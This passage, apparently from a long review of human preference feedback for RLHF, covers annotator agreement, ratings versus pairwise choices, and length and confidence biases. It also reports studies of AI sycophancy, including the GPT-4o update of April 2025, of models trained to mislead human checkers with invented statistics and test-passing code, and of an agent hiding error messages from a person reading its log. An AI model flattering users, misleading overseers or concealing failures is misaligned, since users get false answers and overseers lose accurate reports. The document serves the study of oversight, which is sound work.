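Two people who flip coins agree on half of all two-way choices, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

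The same figure can arise in quite different ways. Suppose every pair has a better response, and each annotator independently picks it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives a ≈ 0.84, so roughly one choice in six is wrong. Alternatively, annotators might see a clear difference in 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. They would then agree on all the clear pairs and half the rest, which is also 73% of pairs.

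Extra votes can help distinguish independent errors from guessing, because a majority vote corrects some independent errors but doesn't make guesses more accurate. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 78% if the annotators' errors were independent, and not at all if they were guessing. More votes therefore seem to remove much of the inconsistency, at least for summaries.

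However, a vote can't show that the outvoted person was wrong. The result would be the same if one person in six simply preferred a different kind of summary. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, which is better evidence of mistakes. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, although it can also pressure people to give in.

### Near-ties

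Many disagreements are about whether two responses differ enough to report. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between calling a tie and choosing a response. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time, but they chose opposite responses only 10% of the time.

Allowing ties lowers the agreement rate but makes the data more informative, because the developer learns which pairs are close. Leaving ties out of the calculation raised Zheng and colleagues' agreement rate from 63% to 81%, partly by removing the hardest pairs. People forced to choose on every pair would probably agree less than 81% of the time.

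When people compared persuasive arguments without a tie option, agreement was only 56%, for a kappa of about 0.12. Everyone counted in that result had passed two attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

How close a comparison is also seems to depend on the pair itself, not only on the person judging it. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) gave four people 100 pairs of grammatical corrections that three AI judges had compared. The people reached consensus on 62% of the pairs where the AI judges had been unanimous, but on only 38% of those where the AI judges had split.

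Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for ambiguous pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used a public reward model trained on these comparisons to score all 160,800 pairs. In 26% of them, the model gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. An earlier version, trained only on other data, had done so in 43%.

They then had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator 34% of the time when both versions of the reward model disagreed with them, and 86% of the time when both versions agreed with the annotator. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. The researchers read samples themselves and often couldn't tell the responses apart either.

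The 73% probably overstates the problem, since adequate and excellent answers get the same yes-or-no mark for helpfulness. Unreliable labels could also explain nearly all of the 26%. Anthropic's annotators and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each label would be right about 75% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would contradict a quarter of them. Developers whose reward model disagrees with a quarter of human choices should therefore check those choices before concluding that the model is wrong.

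### Asking the same person twice

The most direct test of consistency is to ask people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, brought back ten participants after three days and showed them the same pairs with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in about 59% of those where they had first called it only "slightly better." The researchers then tested their models only on the choices marked "much better."

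With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Participants could also answer "about the same," so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none. Even so, if someone matches their own earlier choice only about 70% of the time, two people who agree at that rate may want exactly the same things.

Some judgments are more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then rate some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings were highly stable. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality because it doesn't require weighing one strength against another.

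Repeated questions, combined with easy test questions and other people's answers, can separate the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Easy test questions | Same question again | Compared with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often wrong | Often a different answer | Disagrees at random |
| Near-tie | Right | Often a different answer | Everyone is split |
| Different values | Right | Same answer | Disagrees in a pattern |
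| Different reading of the instructions | Right | Same answer | Disagrees in a pattern |

The last two causes look identical. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of the word "helpful," which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both annotators can be perfectly consistent, so a developer would have to interview them to discover that they interpreted the word differently.

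The InstructGPT project gives a rough estimate of how much choices depend on the individual annotator. It split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they learned carried over to new people. But all the annotators worked under the same instructions, and the gap might be larger on questions where people's values differ.

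### Removing inconsistent annotators

Developers often respond to inconsistency by dropping the people responsible for it, which almost automatically raises the agreement rate. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six annotators and left one out because that person agreed with the others 49% of the time, compared with 56% among the other five. Those five may have agreed more because they were more careful, or just because they were more alike.

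Filtering out annotators doesn't always improve training. In the summarization project, leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Those annotators had passed paid training, so their choices probably still contained useful information.

There is a stronger case for filtering unpaid users, some of whom click at random. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from how often that user picks the stronger of two models, and they report that filtering by this estimate improved the models they trained on the remaining data. But the filter needs a long history of clicks from each user. Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 60% of the time. After 100 clicks, random clickers will have picked it 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A cutoff at 55% would misjudge about one user in six.

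Cai and Li suggest estimating how often attentive people prefer the stronger model by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, the standard error of that estimate would be about 7 percentage points, which is most of the difference between how often an attentive user prefers the stronger model and how often one who chooses at random does.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of individual prompts from 0 to 100, so the result is not direct evidence about choices between responses.

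The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Many verdicts seem close enough to change with almost any change in the panel, and consistency itself seems to account for only part of the effect.

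The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful because it doesn't use repeated questions. It divides the variance of a person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of a random set of that person's ratings. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 therefore looks more consistent than one who gives a cautious question 20 and a dangerous request 95, though the second rater may have read more carefully. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

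The paper makes a good case that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. It persisted among people who passed attention checks, and their demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. The paper leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Ratings against choices

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people's ratings and choices lead to the same preferences. They had 13 Mechanical Turk workers compare 500 pairs of Alpaca's answers and another 13 rate each answer separately from 1 to 7. Four people judged every item, and the researchers combined three of their judgments. They then converted the ratings into choices, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie.

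| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first answer** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second answer** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random answers with the same mix of ties and choices. But most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a choice in the other, and only 14.2% of pairs had opposite choices. When neither result was a tie, the choices matched about two-thirds of the time.

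Different people used each format, so differences between people may have caused some of these conflicts. The paper's measure of agreement gives half credit when only one side reports a tie. By that measure, the formats matched on 63.1% of pairs, while a single annotator who compared answers matched the majority of three others on 62.7%. Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have had some effect, because the 63.1% compares two combined judgments, which should match more often than a single judgment and a combined one.

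Bansal and colleagues also found signs that people look for different things in each format. In one case, the people comparing two answers preferred the one with more information and found the other dull. The people rating them separately marked the more informative answer down for not following the instructions.

The format also affected which trained model looked better. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to supply both kinds of feedback at scale and trained a reward model on each. For 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picked answers against those from an older OpenAI model.

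| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating them | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons gave clearly better results than training on ratings when people judged responses by comparing them. When people judged by rating, the difference was only 0.7 points, which means little with 553 prompts. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore be partly measuring how well the model has learned that format.

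The closest later test with people is *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents handling private information. Annotators chose the better response in each pair and marked whether each response leaked something private or omitted something necessary.

| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 78.1% | 0.61 |
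| Whether a response leaks information | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Whether a response omits information | 75.8% | 0.12 |

The raw percentages are nearly equal, but annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, and two people marking that share at random would agree about 72% of the time. After correcting for chance, choices were slightly more consistent than the leak labels. Kappa for omissions was low mostly because omissions were rare. These labels answer a specific yes-or-no question, so they are a poor substitute for ratings of overall quality.

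Evidence about ratings alone is mixed. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, where 1 is perfect. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found someone in the PRISM data who had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. It selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how common the problem is.

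### AI judges

AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three models agreed with one another about 80% of the time but agreed with people only about 70% of the time.

Some of this agreement may come from shared biases. All three models favored the second response, and one picked it more than 60% of the time. People showed no such bias. AI judges are also inconsistent across formats. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's ratings conflicted with its choices on 58% of pairs, almost the same share as for people.

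An AI judge can agree with a human majority more often than two people agree with each other without being a better judge than they are, because a majority vote removes some individual error. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI judge sided with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. A fairer comparison for the 72% is the average share of people who sided with the majority, which was 65%.

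### An experiment that would settle the matter

The best evidence that people make fewer errors when comparing still comes from Shah and colleagues' simple tasks, such as judging the areas of circles. None of these studies shows that choices between language model responses are more consistent than ratings of them. People often changed their choices when asked again after three days, and ratings ranged from almost perfectly consistent to erratic.

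A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs in both formats, half starting with ratings and half with choices, then repeat both several days later in the reverse order. Both formats would allow ties. Researchers could then compare how often a person's ratings contradict their choices with how often their choices contradict their earlier choices. If the two rates were equal, switching formats would add nothing to people's ordinary inconsistency.

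Detecting a difference of five percentage points, such as 73% against 78%, takes roughly 1,200 repeated pairs in each format. At the 50 cents per label that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses in its cost estimates, the experiment would cost only about $3,600. If researchers planted errors in some of the pairs, the experiment would also show which format makes people more likely to catch them.

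## What annotators reward and what they fail to notice

Annotators can all agree and still be wrong if they like the same irrelevant quality or miss the same mistake. Collecting more choices averages out random errors but not shared ones. Whether a different format would help depends on what the annotators noticed. An annotator who sees that a response is useful but padded can't express both judgments in one choice, but could by rating usefulness and concision separately. If the annotator doesn't realize that a statistic is made up, they will miss the error whether they are asked for a choice, a rating or an explanation.

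### Longer answers

Models often write longer responses after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: human choices between long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes (Stack), and conversations in which a model had written a good and a bad response on request (RLCD).

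| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row comes from sorting responses into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward barely rose within groups, so nearly all of the gain came from longer responses.

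For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses highest at a chosen length. This worked about as well as ordinary RLHF. The AI judges that decided the win rates may also favor long responses, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of the time with responses averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

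Annotators are only partly to blame for reward models scoring longer responses higher. In all three datasets, annotators chose the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Because annotators' choices are recorded without their reasons, the reward model may learn to reward length when annotators liked a useful example, which is harder to detect than length. Asking annotators for their reasons might prevent that mistake.

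Singhal and colleagues also tried to correct the length bias with a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and the removal of long responses from training. Each method shortened the output in some cases, but none worked on every dataset, and some stopped the model from learning. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer responses had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the same correction left most of the correlation in place. Some developers instead correct for length when they test a model, as in the chat benchmark that Pásztor and colleagues used in 2025. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't change what the reward model has learned.

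### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to rate the quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Other annotators marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

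In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either with authority or with caution, without telling the annotators. To estimate the true error rate, they also checked a sample of 300 responses for each kind of error themselves. The annotators missed some factual errors, and they missed more in confident responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

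The correlation between confidence and quality ratings was 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the rating, since good answers may sound more confident. The evidence that RLHF makes models sound more confident is also preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than other models whose responses got the same quality ratings, but those models differed from it in many other ways.

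Annotators in these experiments saw two responses at a time but rated each separately instead of choosing between them, so replacing choices with ratings doesn't remove the effect of tone. Asking directly about facts doesn't remove it either, because the annotators who missed the errors were answering that question. In an attention check, some responses belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

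### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy was common among chat assistants in 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

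The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used the results to predict which response the annotators chose. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

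A separate test compared a response that agreed with the user against a truthful one for each of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time. Human annotators usually preferred the explained correction too, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The annotators weren't the users who held the false belief, so they had no pride to protect, and they couldn't look anything up. Some of their apparent preference for flattery on the hardest items may therefore come from not knowing the right answer.

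The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to it.

More recent measurements support a narrower claim. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. They used an AI judge to mark how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

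| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable response led the less agreeable one by 14.5 points when the user had stated a valid fact, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim. Arena was more worrying because the gap rose to 23.4 points on such invalid claims. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to these claims, by 2.3 points.

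The three datasets used much the same format, so it can't explain these differences, but their annotators and instructions differed. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, while Community Alignment sampled people across countries to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative group and rebalancing the data, so that the cases in which a user needs correcting don't favor agreement. They also describe a problem that the format does cause. If users in a dataset are usually right, annotators will choose agreeable responses for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement itself.

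Assistants also agree with users for reasons that don't involve annotators. When the same researchers put a short profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users stated a wrong belief and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

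### How training enlarges a small bias

A preference of 59% sounds mild, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy then changes the probability of agreement by

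p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all responses. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p(1 − p) is close to zero and little changes unless the difference in rewards is very large.

If 59% of annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeing response a reward 0.36 higher. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 26% of the time with β at 1, 34% with β at 0.5, and 90% with β at 0.1.

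However, annotators can prefer agreement in most pairs without causing this, because scores depend on the size of the majorities. Suppose agreeing responses win 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% in the last pair, where agreement would be dangerous. On the Bradley–Terry scale, agreement scores 0.20 higher in each of the nine pairs, for a total of 1.81, while correction scores 2.20 higher in the last. The reward model therefore scores correction higher on average. This holds for light training, but under heavier training, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse the result.

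To see how common the problem is, the researchers used public reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the average scores of 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N responses, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others, consistent with the theory.

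Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the policy as little as possible. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.36, equal to the agreeing response's lead. They do not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing that the user is wrong.

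One conjecture is that people who judge replies to their own prompts, as in the Anthropic and Meta projects, favor replies that match their own mistakes. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would weaken this effect unless the judges shared those mistakes, but this has not been tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the earlier version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

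OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

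Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behavior even when the metrics looked good.

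This episode is better evidence about user approval than about pairwise comparison, though people often cite it as a failure of RLHF. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a single response, and is also the person being flattered. OpenAI didn't reveal what made up its main reward signal, so the episode doesn't show that comparisons by hired annotators would have been safer. It does show that a rating of one response can reward flattery at least as easily as a choice between two can. The warning came from people whose job was to judge the model against a written standard.

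### Wrong answers that look right

Annotators who want the truth can still approve a false answer if they can't tell it's false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more likely. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and annotators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and annotators had ten minutes to test it. The 35 annotators for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew the programming language well.

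The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on choices from Arena and one on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human data for programming. Annotators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They then compared each model's outputs before and after RLHF.

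| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often annotators approved an output | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Annotators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Annotators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

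The models' true accuracy hardly improved. On the reading task, the trained model cited invented statistics, quoted the story selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, its code became harder to read but passed the simple tests that annotators wrote. In one case, its program passed all the annotator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the annotator's first test.

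Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Annotators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one on the reading task, and up to $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence on the programming task. They spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

A later replication attempt, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raised serious doubts about the study's training setup. It found that the software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only learn to sound convincing.

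Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but some other change must have helped stop the decline. They did not repeat the part with human annotators.

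*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that training software commonly truncates long inputs. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, since real annotators don't have time to check every answer against a long text. The programming result is less affected, because the software truncated only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. But the reward in the programming experiment came from two easy tests rather than from people's choices.

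The human results still show that a model trained against a judge who can't check its answers can become better at fooling people. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, which depends on how much the judge can see.

### Judging only what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies this dependence in theory. In one example, an AI agent installs software while a person sees only a log of its work. The agent can run a command that hides error messages, so a clean log may mean success or a hidden failure. Suppose the person values success at 5 and failure at −5, and suspects that one clean log in ten hides a failure. They then value a clean log at 4 on average and a visible failure at −5, so the agent gains 9 points each time it hides a failure, without doing any better work.

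In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest that developers estimate what annotators believed and interpret their feedback accordingly. In a well-known early case, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the mistake could still learn from their approval that people want the robot to hold the ball.

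One model of feedback represents a response as a collection of features. The response's true value is the sum of the amounts of each feature, weighted by how much the person cares about that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, calculated from the amounts they *believe* the response has.

Suppose an annotator cares whether an answer gives sources and whether those sources exist, but never checks that they exist. The annotator always believes that both features are present or both are absent, so their feedback reveals only the combined value, say 10. The two features might be worth 1 and 9, or 9 and 1. An answer with invented sources has only the first feature, so its true value could be either 1 or 9. No amount of further feedback given without checking would settle which, but feedback on a single answer whose sources the annotator had found to be fake would. Lang and Forré proved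 more generally that the uncertainty disappears if the annotator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can actually occur.

Their proof assumes that people can state the exact value of everything they see, which is far more than a choice conveys, so replacing choices with perfectly accurate ratings wouldn't solve the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in practice. Annotators can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless they check the sources, an expensive step that preference pipelines leave out.

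### Help for annotators who know less than the model

Hiring experts is one remedy, and it works as long as the experts can still find the errors. Hosking and colleagues caught factual mistakes that their annotators had missed by checking more carefully. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced programmers, and the trained model's programs still misled them.

Another approach is to have AI models help with the checking. Wen and colleagues list several ways to do this, including breaking a task into smaller steps, generating tests for a program, and writing critiques of an answer. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues reported that AI critics help people catch bugs in AI-written code, and Khan and colleagues found that judges reached more truthful answers after two models had argued opposite sides. Wen and colleagues caution that most such studies didn't test the methods on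 the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. Skywork's project offers more direct evidence about training. Its annotators' work helped the reward model far more when they had guidelines, search engines and AI tools, with no change of format.

Annotators could also wait to judge a response until they know its consequences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not report in either of its accounts how well this worked. Waiting should help most with flattery and bad advice, whose effects users eventually feel. It would do little about an invented citation that the user never looks up, and a good decision can still turn out badly through chance. Waiting also slows training, because the policy may have changed before the annotators give their verdict.

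Tasks with definite answers can be checked automatically, without human judgment. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared two ways of picking the best of 4,096 responses that a deliberately sycophantic model wrote to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the response picked using Claude 2's reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses.

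But a weak automatic check can be as easy to satisfy as a hurried annotator. The misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' study came from training on an automatic check that ran only two simple tests. Automatic checks can also be wrong because the people who write the reference answers make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, automatically grades only the final answers. If a reference answer were wrong, this grading would mark a correct response wrong.

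### Which faults other formats would share

The table compares how ratings, stakes and rubrics would deal with these faults if the same people did the judging with the same information.

| Fault | Ratings | Stakes | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model mistakes length for usefulness | Less likely if people rate the two separately | Still likely | Less likely if one line covers padding |
| Confident tone hides factual errors | Still likely | Less likely only if someone checks the facts | Still likely if people judge by impression |
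| People reward agreement with a mistaken user | Still likely | Less likely only if someone checks the facts | Depends on the wording |
| People can't see the error | Still likely | Still likely, unless the stake pays for a real check | Still likely, unless a line requires a check they can do |

Stakes could even make matters worse if other annotators decide who was right, because annotators would lose more points for correctly rejecting wrong answers as the model got better at misleading people. Suppose annotators bet points on whether an answer is correct, and win their stake if a second annotator agrees but lose it otherwise. In the reading task with the Arena reward, people approved 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards. Before RLHF, an annotator who approved a wrong answer would therefore lose an average of 0.07 points per point staked. After RLHF, that annotator would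 gain 0.40, and one who correctly rejected the answer would lose 0.40.

A rubric can have the bias written into it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Training a small model on such rubrics made it slightly more likely to agree when it shouldn't. The researchers had searched thousands of qualities for those most likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones sometimes increased this tendency and sometimes reduced it, so the risk they found lies in how a rubric is worded rather than in using rubrics at all.

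Comparing two responses may help annotators notice errors they would miss when judging one response by itself. The annotators in Wen and colleagues' study saw only one answer and one argument for it. If they had also seen a response that contradicted it, they would at least have known that one of the two was wrong. Most annotators in Sharma and colleagues' study chose the truth when they compared a good explanation with a persuasive falsehood. The benefit disappears when both responses contain the same error, which is likely when both come from the same model.

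## Whether richer feedback trains better models

An annotator who notices a fault can usually say more about it than a choice between two responses can record. Developers have tried to collect that detail as ranked lists, ratings of separate qualities, marked passages, written critiques, edits and rubrics. Models trained on richer feedback have often beaten models trained on choices or single scores, but few of the experiments changed only the feedback format.

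### One email in seven formats

In an example from *PrivacyAlign*, an aid worker asks an AI agent to email a logistics officer about the households due for emergency rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. Email A gives only this information. Email B adds each household's medical notes, including arm measurements of malnourished children. All three annotators preferred A.

The choice and the critique in the table come from one of those annotators. The other entries illustrate what each format would record. The ranked list includes an imaginary third email, C, that leaves out the registration numbers.

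| Format | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better |
| Ranked list | A, then C, then B |
| Ratings by attribute | Email B: completeness 5 out of 5, privacy 1 out of 5 |
| Marked passage | The note under each household in B, marked as private |
| Written critique | "B leaks sensitive medical information" |
| Edit | Email B with the notes deleted |
| Rubric | Gives family sizes and registration numbers (2 points): yes. Leaves out medical details (3 points): no |

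### From annotation to training signal

Ranked lists need only a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula. If an annotator picks the best response from a set, the chance of picking response y is

exp(r_y) / (sum of exp(r) over the whole set)

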